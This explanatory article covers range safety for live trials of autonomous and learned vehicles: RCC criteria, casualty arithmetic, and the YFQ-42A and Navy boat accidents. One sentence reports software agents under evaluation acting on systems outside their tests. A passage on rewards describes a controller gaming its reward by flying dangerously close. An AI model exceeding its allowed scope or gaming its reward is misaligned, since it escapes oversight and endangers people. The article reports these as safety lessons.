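# Range safety and real-world trials of autonomous and learning systems

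## What is a live trial, and what does range safety protect?

Range safety is the work of keeping a test's danger to people and property within set limits, whatever the test vehicle does. A range is an area of land, sea or airspace that its owner sets aside for hazardous tests and controls while they run. American examples include White Sands in New Mexico and the naval ranges at China Lake and Point Mugu in California. The people who run such ranges agree on common standards through the Range Commanders Council. The council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019) says that national ranges exist so that dangerous tests and training can take place without endangering the public.

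A live trial tests the real vehicle in real air, water or traffic. Autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles all need live trials before anyone can rely on them, and they often enter those trials with undiscovered faults. One safety problem listed in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is that testing may often have to begin before anyone fully understands a system's hazards. Range safety staff therefore assume that the vehicle may do something unplanned, and they arrange the test to keep people out of its way.

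### Autonomous systems and learned components

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a time without continuous human control. A learned component is software whose behaviour came from training on data, or from trial and error, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from AI, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, autonomy means handing a task to a machine, AI is one way to get the task done, and machine learning is one branch of AI.

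Autonomy and learning can occur separately. An autopilot that uses only hand-written rules to pick a route around a storm and land the aircraft is autonomous but has no learned parts. A crewed patrol aircraft may carry an image classifier that learned from thousands of photographs to mark ships on a screen, while the crew still flies the aircraft and makes the decisions. Many vehicles combine the two. The guidebook's example is a self-driving ground vehicle that uses machine learning to interpret camera images and may use a planner built on written rules to choose the route. The amount of human control can also change within one journey. The same vehicle might drive itself on a clear road, then stop at a construction site and call a remote operator to steer it through.

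The distinction matters for testing because autonomy removes the person who would have noticed and corrected a problem, while learning makes problems harder to predict. Testing the learned component alone is not enough. The guidebook compares this component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a separate unit and then in the finished aircraft, because some faults appear only when the parts work together.

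### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, such as a cracked fuel line or a faulty altitude sensor. Risk combines the probability of a mishap with its severity. Containment means keeping a hazard inside an area where it can't hurt anyone outside the test, because the area is empty or the range controls who is in it. A flight termination system is onboard equipment that ends the flight in a controlled way when the vehicle becomes dangerous, for example by cutting the engine.

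Expected casualties are the average number of deaths and serious injuries that analysts predict for a test, or for each flight hour. Analysts list the ways in which the test could hurt people, multiply the probability *p* of each by the average number of casualties *c* it would cause, and add up the results:

*E* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Suppose a flight has one chance in 10,000 of crashing near a farm, with 0.2 casualties on average, and one chance in a million of crashing in a town, with five. The expected number of casualties is 0.00002 + 0.000005 = 0.000025 per flight, or one in every 40,000 such flights. The town crash contributes only a fifth of that total, yet people would fear it most. The average doesn't show this, so the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) treats catastrophic accidents separately.

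### One trial, from planning to debrief

Suppose a small company has built an uncrewed jet. Written rules run its basic flight controls. When the jet has to follow another aircraft, a learned component decides how to steer. It learned to do this in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives rewards for good outcomes. The company now wants to know whether the jet can follow a real, crewed aircraft.

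The company first needs a range. Access has become easier. Smith (2026), in *ATEC Opens Army Test Ranges to Industry Through New Scheduling Portal*, reported in August that the US Army had opened four American test ranges and a site in Morocco to private companies, which can request time without a prior federal contract. On the national ranges, companies usually begin by submitting a planning document called the Program Introduction. The Range Commanders Council urges them to send it early, even with gaps, because it alerts several offices at once, including scheduling, environmental planning, radio-frequency management and security. Security staff want to know what the jet's sensors could record of other people's secret projects. The range safety office asks for a description of the vehicle, its performance and accident history, the operators' qualifications and the test plan. It may also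 require an independent flight safety system, and a company that learns this late may have to redesign its aircraft.

The company, as the range user, also supplies a hazard analysis covering the ways the jet can fail, the single faults that could bring it down, the software hazards, and the dangers specific to that range. If the analysis falls short, safety specialists from outside the project may do their own. The test team breaks the company's aim into test points, each a manoeuvre at a stated speed, height and distance, and writes down safety limits for them. The US Air Force Test Center's *AFTCI 91-202* requires this kind of system-safety work in planning and conducting all the centre's test projects, and each organisation under the centre adds a detailed local review. The 412th Test Wing's *412TW Test Safety Handbook* gathers the rules and good practice for Edwards Air Force Base in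 California.

The range safety officer, who leads the safety work on the range's side, has a narrower concern than the test team, which looks at how well the learned component follows the other aircraft. The officer wants to know where the jet could go if it misbehaved, who would be underneath, and whether the range could track and stop it. The officer then sends this analysis to the range commander.

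The range commander, or a senior official whom the commander names, decides whether a flight can go ahead. The Range Commanders Council words the question as "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" The answer depends on whether the company has recognised the hazards and found controls for them, how vulnerable the range is, and whether any safeguards the flight needs will work. A commander may accept a risk above the range's own limits when the mission warrants it, but has to understand the extra risk and the benefit, and record the decision in a formal waiver. This separates the person who wants the flight from the person responsible for the danger, but only partly, because commanders also have to keep the range useful and collect payment from its users. In Britain, a contractor that runs a range approves work through its own table of delegated authority, according to how much risk remains,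 under DOSR's *Updated MOD Policy for TERP Ranges* (2026), a notice from the regulator of military explosives safety.

On the day of the flight, the range closes a block of airspace to everyone outside the test. The test director calls the test points, the company's operators supervise the jet from a ground station, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away. Safety monitors watch the limits and can stop the test if the jet exceeds one or the team skips a precaution. The range safety officer follows the jet on the range's own tracking equipment, which does not depend on the position the jet reports.

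Suppose the control link drops on the third run. A "fly home" routine turns the jet towards a holding area, and the officer checks that it is going there. If it headed for the boundary instead, the officer would order termination under rules the commander approved before take-off. The developer may also take part. Under NASA's *GSFC-STD-8009 Tailoring Matrix* (2023), range users at the Wallops range in Virginia help evaluate data during the flight, for mission control or termination, where the safety office requires it.

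After the imagined jet lands, the company and the test team compare what it did with what they had predicted. They need to explain both the lost link and the fly-home routine, even though the routine worked. Wallops requires users to hand over post-flight data and to join the investigation of any failure or anomaly. The 2018 criteria call for checking whether the precautions worked and making any adjustments before the next test. As the vehicle matures, the range can relax some of its controls.

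### Whom the range protects

Much of the planning depends on who might be hurt. The Range Commanders Council's 2023 standard, which covers rockets, missiles and artillery, distinguishes three groups. Mission-essential personnel are the people the operation needs, including trainees if the commander can justify their presence. Neighbouring operations personnel have no part in the test but know it is happening and must stay nearby for safety, security or other critical work. The general public is everyone else, including people who work on the base but have no role in the test or a neighbouring operation, such as an office clerk.

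The standard limits the public's risk to the background risk people already bear from comparable involuntary, government-regulated activities. Mission-essential personnel may face as much risk as people in comparable high-risk occupations, and for a single mission the standard allows each of them ten times the risk of injury it allows each member of the public. The main justification is consent. A test engineer took the job knowing what it involved, while a farmer beyond the boundary never agreed to the risk and may not know that a flight is under way.

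Consent is a weaker justification when the person is a soldier under orders or a contractor who would lose pay by staying away. This is partly offset because people on the test have been briefed and know where to shelter. The same reasoning applies to neighbouring workers, who gain nothing from the test but can take cover if someone warns them in time. Under the standard, planners should therefore arrange ways to tell them about a mishap as it happens.

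That standard does not cover uncrewed aircraft, which fall under the 2018 criteria. The criteria borrow many of the standard's definitions, and their general rule is that a test of an uncrewed aircraft must pose no more risk than a test of a piloted one. Both documents put containment first. If the aircraft can come down only on empty desert, there is no need to decide how much risk people on the ground should bear.

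Range safety protects people first. Planners also route flights around fuel depots, power plants and ammunition stores, where a crash could trigger a worse accident, and around costly equipment and culturally sensitive sites. They must protect other aircraft from collision and the range's own work from disruption, because a single stray vehicle or badly chosen radio frequency can halt everyone else's tests.

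### Developmental and operational tests

The imagined flight is a developmental test, meant to help engineers find faults and check the jet against its specification. An operational test evaluates whether the system does its job with typical users in realistic conditions. For the jet, that might mean an ordinary squadron flying a mock mission in poor weather, without the company's engineers at hand.

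The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally separated developmental testing from operational testing. An aircraft had to pass developmental testing, which emphasized safe flight and technical performance, before it moved on to operational testing. If it failed there, it went back. This worked well for most weapon systems for about seventy years, but the report concludes that it fails for AI. A learned model in service is certain to meet conditions that were absent from its training data. Its developers then retrain it, and the retrained model needs testing again, so development has no single end point.

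Developmental and operational tests pose different problems for range safety. A developmental flight may push an immature vehicle towards its limits, but specialists are in charge and few people are nearby. An operational test uses a more mature vehicle and puts it among people who know it less well.

### Why simulation cannot replace the flight

A simulator can run the pursuit thousands of times, in conditions too dangerous to fly, without hurting anyone. For these reasons, the Department of Defense recommends heavy use of simulation, but to complement live testing, not replace it. Simulation is limited by what engineers call the reality gap, the difference between a simulated world and the one in which the vehicle has to work.

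Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the sensors. A simulated camera may show a clean outline of the aircraft ahead, while a real camera's image is affected by glare, vibration and dirt on the lens. Making the simulated image more realistic takes money and computing power. Weather and light also change during a flight, and each change that engineers add makes the model more complicated. Timing is another problem. The great advantage of simulation is that it can run faster than real time, but some decision-making software works properly only in real time. Speeding up the simulation can therefore make the result less realistic, and running it at normal speed gives up much of the advantage.

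Radio links vary with the place and the day, so the Range Commanders Council wants ranges to be able to detect interference during a flight. Other people are even harder to model. The pilot of the lead aircraft may turn late, or react to the jet behind in a way that no simulated pilot did. Military systems add another difficulty, because adversaries hide how they would behave.

Test teams can narrow the gap by mixing methods. In live, virtual and constructive testing, real vehicles share an exercise with people in simulators (the virtual part) and with fully simulated players (the constructive part). The imagined jet could first fly alone in real airspace while it follows an aircraft that exists only in software. Its engine, radio and timing would be real, and there would be no piloted aircraft ahead for it to hit.

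Even so, a simulator contains only what its builders knew or guessed. Range safety specialists call the hazards the builders did not think of epistemic hazards, meaning dangers that come from not yet knowing how a system can fail. The 2018 criteria warn of them particularly in vehicles with few flight hours. A range can deal with them in three ways: plan for the bad outcome, change or cancel the part of the test that might produce it, or have the commander knowingly accept it. None of these requires knowing the cause in advance, so a team can plan for the jet leaving the range without knowing why it might.

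## Why is a learned system harder to test safely?

Before a hazardous test, a team lists what could go wrong and finds a control for each hazard. Most of the list comes from earlier accidents, the design documents and the physics of the vehicle. These sources reveal fewer of the hazards of a learned system, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The team therefore has to discover some hazards by running the test that the list was meant to make safe.

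In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense points out that it is far easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it doesn't. Calling a system safe means claiming that certain hazards don't exist. One crash is enough to disprove that claim, but even a hundred uneventful flights can't show what would happen on the next one in different weather. This is true of any machine, but it is a serious concern for people who test autonomous systems. Participants surveyed at a 2022 workshop on the subject identified safety as the most critical challenge.

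### Behaviour between the test points

Flight testers fly a selection of the possible combinations of speed, height and load, and infer the rest. O’Connor describes the method in *The Right Stuff for AI*, drawing on experience as a US Air Force flight test engineer. Testers begin with taxi runs, then take off, fly briefly around the landing pattern and land. From there they move step by step into more demanding conditions, a process called envelope expansion, until they have shown safe performance at the limits of the design.

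The steps between tests can be fairly wide because engineers can use physics to predict what happens between them. Suppose a team has measured the load on a wing at 300 and 400 knots and wants to know the load at 350 knots at the same height. The pressure of the moving air grows with the square of the speed, so at 350 knots it should be (350/300)², or about 1.36, times the pressure at 300. The team can check the formula against its two measurements and then use it for the speeds between them. An aircraft's behavior can also change suddenly, as in a stall, when a wing loses lift. But engineers know from aerodynamics roughly where to expect a stall, so they can approach it slowly and with height to spare.

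No comparable formula covers a learned controller. The imagined jet that has learned to follow another aircraft may steer smoothly at 300 metres and at 200 metres behind the leader, yet turn the wrong way at 250 metres when the leader banks in front of a bright cloud. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, until the network does well on its examples, but this does not guarantee that its response at 250 metres will fall between its responses at 200 and 300 metres.

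*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, also warns that a slightly different state could lead to a drastically different control action. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces an extreme example from image recognition. A well-known network, AlexNet, correctly labelled a photograph of a school bus, but labelled the bus an ostrich after changes to many of the pixels that were too slight for a person to see. The example proves that tiny changes in input can drastically change the output. But because someone had to design those changes, it is poor evidence of how often this would happen to a vehicle by accident.

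Sharp boundaries also make risk harder to calculate. Engineers can run a hundred fuel pumps until they break and calculate a mean time between failures. But a trained network does not wear out, and AIAA expects the finished controller to be deterministic in most cases, meaning it will respond to exactly the same state in the same way every time. A fault in such a controller therefore has no failure rate of its own. It appears whenever the vehicle meets the condition that triggers it, and engineers may not know what that condition is or how common it is.

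In the formula for expected casualties, analysts can still estimate *c*, the harm a crash would do, from the vehicle's weight and speed and the number of people below. They have much less information for estimating *p*, the probability of the crash. AIAA therefore considers severity a valid measure for autonomous aircraft but doubts that likelihood is always useful. It thinks engineers probably need a substitute for likelihood, and that one substitute may not work for every kind of autonomy.

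### A specification that nobody wrote

Test engineers normally check a vehicle's behaviour against a written specification. For a learned component, much of what it should do is defined by the training data or, with reinforcement learning, by the reward. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose vision component has to recognise stop signs. The component may have learned to respond to a certain shade of red, so the vehicle stops for red objects of any shape. A test with real stop signs would not reveal the error, and engineers could not find it by reading the code, because what the component learns depends on the training data as well as the program.

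A learned model is also unreliable on inputs that its training data did not cover, and the National Academies explain why that coverage is so hard to define. A camera image contains so many pixels that, measured pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other. Many projects also use data gathered for a different purpose, so no one decided what the data should include. Existing methods do not reliably recognise new inputs that fall outside that coverage. A test team can use an instrument to check a safety limit that forbids flight above 30,000 feet, but a limit that forbids flight in light unlike that in the training images is much harder to enforce.

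Training rarely removes every error, even on the training examples. The National Academies describe a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, as excellent. Methods for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one is a rate of wrong labels and the other of critical subsystem failures, but the National Academies think the gap is too wide for learning alone to close. They conclude that designers have to expect a good deal of error in perception and build the rest of the system to cope with it.

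A reward can also mislead. If the imagined company rewarded its jet for every second close behind the leader, the jet might score highest by flying dangerously close. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists this danger as "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission. The controller would have learned what its designers rewarded, so a tester who looked only at the score would record a success.

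Hand-written rules do not entirely avoid the problem. The 2025 guidebook describes systems engineers who try to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they require the arm to touch nothing, it cannot also grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list will omit anything added to the bench later. Other teams delete such requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer with little to work from. Requirements for crewed machines could omit these details because a person would infer them.

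### The missing operator

A human operator is also an independent safeguard. A pilot whose altimeter shows 10,000 feet while treetops rush past will stop trusting the altimeter. The Department of Defense calls this a "sanity check" and warns that it may be absent when a system runs with little or no human oversight. The check matters most when the system receives bad information, for instance because an adversary is feeding false data into a radio link. Operators spend years learning to avoid the risks of their machines, and designers would have to build all of that knowledge into software. Much of the responsibility for safety also shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

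The effect of removing the operator from the vehicle is easy to exaggerate. Even with highly trained operators, accidents with the department's systems kill several people every year and destroy equipment worth millions of dollars. People also supervise an uncrewed vehicle on a range, and the range has its own staff to watch it. But supervision from a distance is a weaker safeguard than an operator on board. The guidebook lists remote, delayed and nontechnical oversight among the conditions that make safety harder. If the imagined jet turned towards its leader, an operator on the ground would have to notice the turn on a screen, decide that it was wrong and send a command over a link that adds further delay.

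### The case that the problem is old

Ranges dealt with unpredictable machines long before neural networks flew aircraft. A missile with a jammed fin may fly anywhere its fuel allows, but safety staff can clear the area within its reach without knowing why the fin jammed. A neural network cannot give an aircraft more fuel or stronger wings, so a plan that covers the worst the airframe can do also covers anything the software can make it do.

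Expected casualties equal the probability of a crash, *p*, multiplied by the expected casualties per crash, *c*. If nobody can estimate *p* for a learned system, the analyst can set it to 1, which assumes that the vehicle crashes on every flight. Over empty land *c* is 0, so expected casualties are still 0, and not knowing how the software will behave doesn't change the danger to people on the ground.

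Several of these difficulties are also older than machine learning. The Department of Defense acknowledges that large, complex programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even when they contain nothing learned. In its 2021 guide, the department says autonomy creates "unique safety challenges", but the challenges it lists include refining requirements and the unpredictable behaviour of tightly coupled systems, which troubled engineers well before autonomy. AIAA criticises certification for trying to prove safety and wants developers to identify, rank and reduce threats instead, which is much how range safety staff already work. O'Connor also thinks flight testing has much to offer. Medicine has learned a lot about the human body despite its complexity, and on this view it isn't yet clear whether AI is hard to test by nature or only because testers lack the right instruments and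 the decades of experience that aviation has.

This argument is convincing for people outside the boundary but weaker for those inside, because some tests need people close to the vehicle. The imagined company cannot test how its jet follows a crewed aircraft without a pilot in front of it. For that pilot, *c* is not 0, so *p* matters again, and learning makes *p* hard to estimate.

The argument also assumes that a project can stay behind its boundary. Ranges relax their controls as a vehicle builds up a good record. That record is weaker evidence for a learned controller, which might behave differently in conditions that fall between those it has already met, so a learned vehicle may need empty desert for longer, at considerable cost. Planners also have to know where the boundary is. They can calculate it for an aircraft from speed, fuel and wind, but software has no such physical limits.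 Software agents under evaluation in July 2026 acted on systems outside their tests, according to the independent evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A uncrewed jet crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. General Atomics builds the jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which semi-autonomous aircraft are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of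 gravity.

An autopilot needs correct values for the aircraft's weight and its centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. The weight determines how much lift the aircraft needs, and the centre of gravity affects how sharply the nose rises or falls when a control surface moves. With the wrong values, an autopilot may move the controls too much or too little. Pilots and engineers have had to guard against these errors since the early days of flying.

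The YFQ-42A keeps its basic flying separate from its tactical decisions. The autopilot is part of the flight software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Two other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, are developing the mission autonomy software, or "AI pilot", which chooses manoeuvres based on basic directions from a human operator. The published finding on the crash concerns only the autopilot, which Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes as a new, high-performance design for the prototype.

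The crash therefore fits the view that much of the problem predates learned systems. The published account does not attribute the crash to learned behaviour. Although no one had foreseen the fault, the aircraft hurt nobody because it came down near a company-owned desert airport. A single accident cannot show how learned components would compare over many flights. The account also comes from the manufacturer and its customer, who both wanted the aircraft back in the air because the Air Force planned to choose between it and a rival drone by the end of September.

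Flights resumed in May after a six-week pause and a software change. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the jet had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, at a digital target rather than a real aircraft.

### The Navy boat trials

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats off California. The more dangerous one happened on 23 June, as a support boat towed an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor. The vessel's engine started, and it accelerated past the support boat and capsized it with the captain aboard. Rescuers pulled the captain, who declined medical attention, from the water. According to a Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary investigation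 found that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command. The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and introduced extra procedures.

The second accident was a collision in July, which Reuters revealed on 20 August 2025 from videos and interviews. During a trial meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, BlackSea Technologies and Saronic.

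The causes are much less certain. One person with direct knowledge, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. Two other people said that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not establish fault, and there is no official explanation for the collision.

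None of these accounts identifies a learned component as the cause, although none rules one out. If the anonymous source is right, the trouble arose where products from different companies connect, a risk the Department of Defense warns about in its guidebook. For example, a navigation program may rely on assumptions about movement that are wrong for the vessel carrying it. That can happen with hand-written software as easily as with learned software.

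The June accident doesn't support the idea of unique hazards either. An experienced sailor could have listed an engine starting under tow as a danger, and a physical cut-off would have dealt with it whatever the source of the command. But the accident does show that containment has limits, because an empty ocean would not have protected the captain, whose job was to tow the vessel. Stopping is often the safest thing a faulty boat can do by itself, but in the July collision the stopped boat became an obstacle to other boats moving nearby.

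### Learning by failing

Engineers learned from all three accidents, but people who develop and test weapons disagree about whether that is a respectable way to learn. The Department of Defense names two practices that make safety harder. Under "fly-fix-fly", a team repairs safety failures after they happen instead of looking for them beforehand. A "fail fast" culture, which the department attributes to impatience, produces fragile solutions that fail in safety-critical ways. The guidebook also advises against adding safety monitors to a finished design.

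Many newer defence companies see frequent failure as a sign that testing is working. This view became a public argument in November 2025 over Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described an Air Force test in Florida in which one of the company's Altius drones, released from a plane, nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) appeared the same week. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software idled automatically in May because they had not followed their instructions. In August, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

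Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that test failures were "a natural – and intentional – part" of the company's work. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes a longer reply, in which the company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that critics had picked out a handful of setbacks. Hart, who wrote a book with the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, argued more broadly that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. Even the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, which criticised Anduril on other grounds, accepted in *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet* that test failures are part of the process.

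The Air Force took a similar position after it lost the YFQ-42A. In an Air Force statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the service's fighter programmes, said that the drone programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward". The service prefers to accept risk during development and testing so that crews do not face it in operations. The argument is serious because a fault that testers are too cautious to provoke stays in the vehicle, and soldiers may eventually find it when they have no range safety officer and no way to stop.

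The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they use the word "failure" for very different events. When an Altius falls onto an empty part of a range, the drone is lost but the test yields data. In January 2025 another Anduril drone, the Ghost X, spun out of control during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany and crash-landed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and fixed it, but the crash could have injured someone. One of the company's examples is much closer to what the guidebook recommends. Routine checks at a separate site showed that a software fault could make the Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. The team paused its demonstration and corrected the fault, and the drone flew two days later.

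Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, and DroneXL (2025) noted that Prior cited more than 2,000 hours of tests and deployments without giving a success rate. Even a full count of failures would not show how safely the team tests, because a team that pushes its vehicles hard should have more failures than a cautious one. It would be more useful to know how many of the failures endangered someone, and whether the team had planned for that possibility.

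Who carries the risk also matters. The National Academies observe that people tolerate more danger from a new technology than from a mature one, and give the Wright brothers as an example. But the Wrights were aboard their own aircraft, while a tow-boat captain or a soldier on an exercise may bear a risk that an engineer elsewhere has chosen.

Engineers learn most from a failure when the lesson applies beyond that one case. After a rotor breaks, they can inspect every rotor of the same type. After an autopilot gets the weight wrong, they can correct the calculation and check it across all the loads the aircraft can carry. If the imagined jet turned the wrong way at 250 metres, its engineers would know of one bad condition but have no formula for finding the others, and retraining the controller to fix that one could change its behaviour elsewhere. O'Connor argues that the software industry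 tolerates failure because programmers can repair a program much faster than a flawed aircraft, and because software failures have, until now, rarely killed anyone. Both reasons are weaker when the software is a learned controller in a vehicle.

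## How does a range decide whether an uncrewed vehicle may fly?

A range commander has to decide whether to allow a flight before anyone knows how often the vehicle will fail. The main guide for uncrewed aircraft on American national ranges is the Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria, RCC 323-18. In September 2023 the Range Commanders Council (2023) still listed that edition as current, along with a 2001 supplement that explains the reasoning and calculations. The supplement was written for the previous edition, so some of its details differ from the 2018 criteria.

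The criteria are mainly for experimental aircraft, which have no airworthiness certificate for a commander to rely on. They don't cover small drones that fly under ordinary civil rules. The criteria are also advisory, so each range has to write them into its own rules. Even where the text uses "must", a project can offer an equally safe alternative or ask for a waiver.

### The five criteria

The five criteria cover risk management, expected casualties, property damage, midair collision and the adequacy of safeguards. The council uses several because reviewers who assess a flight in different ways are less likely to miss a hazard.

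Under the risk management criterion, the project estimates how severe and how likely each hazard is, then chooses controls. The estimates must include common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once, and the project must repeat them if the test moves to another range. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001) ranks the controls, following the US military's general safety standard. The best control is to remove the hazard by changing the design or the test, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Procedures and training alone are not enough for a high-risk hazard. If the danger is that the imagined jet will hit the aircraft it follows, the company could, in order of preference, start with a software-only leader, add an automatic break-away, sound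 an alarm in the ground station, or tell the operator to watch the distance.

The property criterion keeps routes away from valuable or dangerous sites, above all during take-off, landing and any flight that continues after a backup system has taken over. The supplement adds that some ranges contain areas littered with unexploded munitions. A team may never recover a drone that falls there, and could lose the evidence of what went wrong.

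To prevent midair collisions, a range can reserve a block of airspace for the test. If other aircraft share the airspace, the project has to compensate for the drone's limited ability to see and avoid them, for example with radar, bright paint or a crewed chase aircraft. Outside military airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve the flight. The supplement cites an estimate that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide and turn away. Two fast jets warned when they are five miles apart may have only 20 to 25 seconds to avoid each other. A remote operator who has to type in a new waypoint and send it by satellite could easily use up the extra time.

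Reserving airspace does not protect the pilot flying ahead of the hypothetical jet, because that pilot is part of the test. The criteria call for briefing the pilot and preparing for the possibility that the jet stops responding to commands, but they set no separate numerical limit on the pilot's risk.

The last criterion is evidence that the safeguards will work. For hardware, the supplement suggests a reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, or at most one failure in a thousand uses. Neither document gives a figure for software safeguards, such as a routine that flies the aircraft home after it loses its control link. Instead, the project has to show that it analysed the software's hazards under an approved safety programme. This is much harder for a learned component, because you can't tell what it will do by reading its code. Projects therefore have good reason to keep learned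 components out of their safeguards.

### Containment, calculation or judgement

An aircraft can meet the casualty criterion in three ways. The council prefers containment, which means keeping the aircraft over unpopulated ground. Range staff confirm that the ground is empty by patrolling it, watching it on video or fencing it off. They also work out whether the aircraft could leave the area, by comparing its maximum range with the distance to the edge and by considering failures such as a jammed control surface. If it could leave, the range may require a flight termination system.

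If the project can't contain the hazard, it has to show fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours, on a route that avoids crowded places such as towns, schools and stadiums. The limit comes from crewed aviation. According to the Range Commanders Council's supplement, US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours from 1980 to 1998. The dead included people who worked around aircraft, such as those killed on a carrier deck in 1981, and people with no connection to flying, such as the victims of the 1998 cable car accident in Italy. The 2018 criteria are stricter than the supplement because they apply the same limit to serious injuries as well as deaths.

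The third way is a qualitative judgement. The range commander must be satisfied that the project has controlled the critical hazards, must understand the weaknesses of the analysis and must accept the remaining risk. The team has to drop the test if there is no compelling need for the data.

The Range Commanders Council's wording is inconsistent about when this third way is available. The introduction to the casualty chapter allows it only when data are too scarce for a calculation *and* the project cannot contain the hazard. The detailed rule joins these conditions with "or" and adds a compelling need for test data as another option. On the looser reading, a commander could use judgement to approve a flight that had already failed the calculation.

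### A worked example

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected casualties per hour = crash rate × lethal area × population density

The supplement's full formula has two more factors, one for the chance that a person who is hit will die and one for the protection that buildings give. Cautious analysts set both to 1, which assumes that every hit is fatal and everyone is outdoors. The lethal area is the ground the wreck sweeps, plus a foot on each side for the width of a person. For a gliding aircraft, the sweep begins where the aircraft descends to six feet above the ground and ends where the wreck stops.

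Suppose the imagined jet crashes once in 1,000 hours and sweeps a strip 10 metres wide and 50 metres long. That is 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres. Over land with one person per square kilometre, the result is:

0.001 × 0.0005 × 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is one expected casualty in two million hours, so the flight passes. Over land with ten people per square kilometre, the figure rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000 hours, and the flight fails. In both cases the jet crashes once every 1,000 hours, which is in the worst band, "frequent", of the supplement's table of probabilities. The first flight passes only because hardly anyone lives below it.

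All three inputs are uncertain. If the wreck swept a strip 500 metres long, the answer would be ten times higher. Census figures can be years out of date, and because they are averages over an area, they can miss a crowded beach or a school. The crash rate is usually the hardest to establish, because a new aircraft has little flight history.

The supplement gives a table for aircraft that have not yet crashed. After 100 hours without a crash, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that an aircraft's crash rate is no higher than about 0.03 per hour. After 300 hours, the bound is about 0.01. That is ten times the rate assumed for the jet, and it raises the result over the emptier land to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which fails. The jet may be as reliable as the company believes, but 300 hours are too few to show it. Since the bound is roughly three divided by the number of hours, the company would need about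 3,000 crash-free hours to support a rate of 0.001.

The company could fly over emptier land instead. When data are extremely scarce, the supplement allows a worst-case assumption, such as one crash per flight hour.

| Crash rate per hour | Basis for the rate | People per km² | Expected casualties per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Company's assumption | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Passes |
| 0.001 | Company's assumption | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Fails |
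| 0.01 | 300 hours without a crash | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Fails |
| 0.01 | 300 hours without a crash | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Passes |
| 1 | Worst case | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Passes |

In the last row there is one person in every 1,000 square kilometres, so the calculation has almost turned back into containment.

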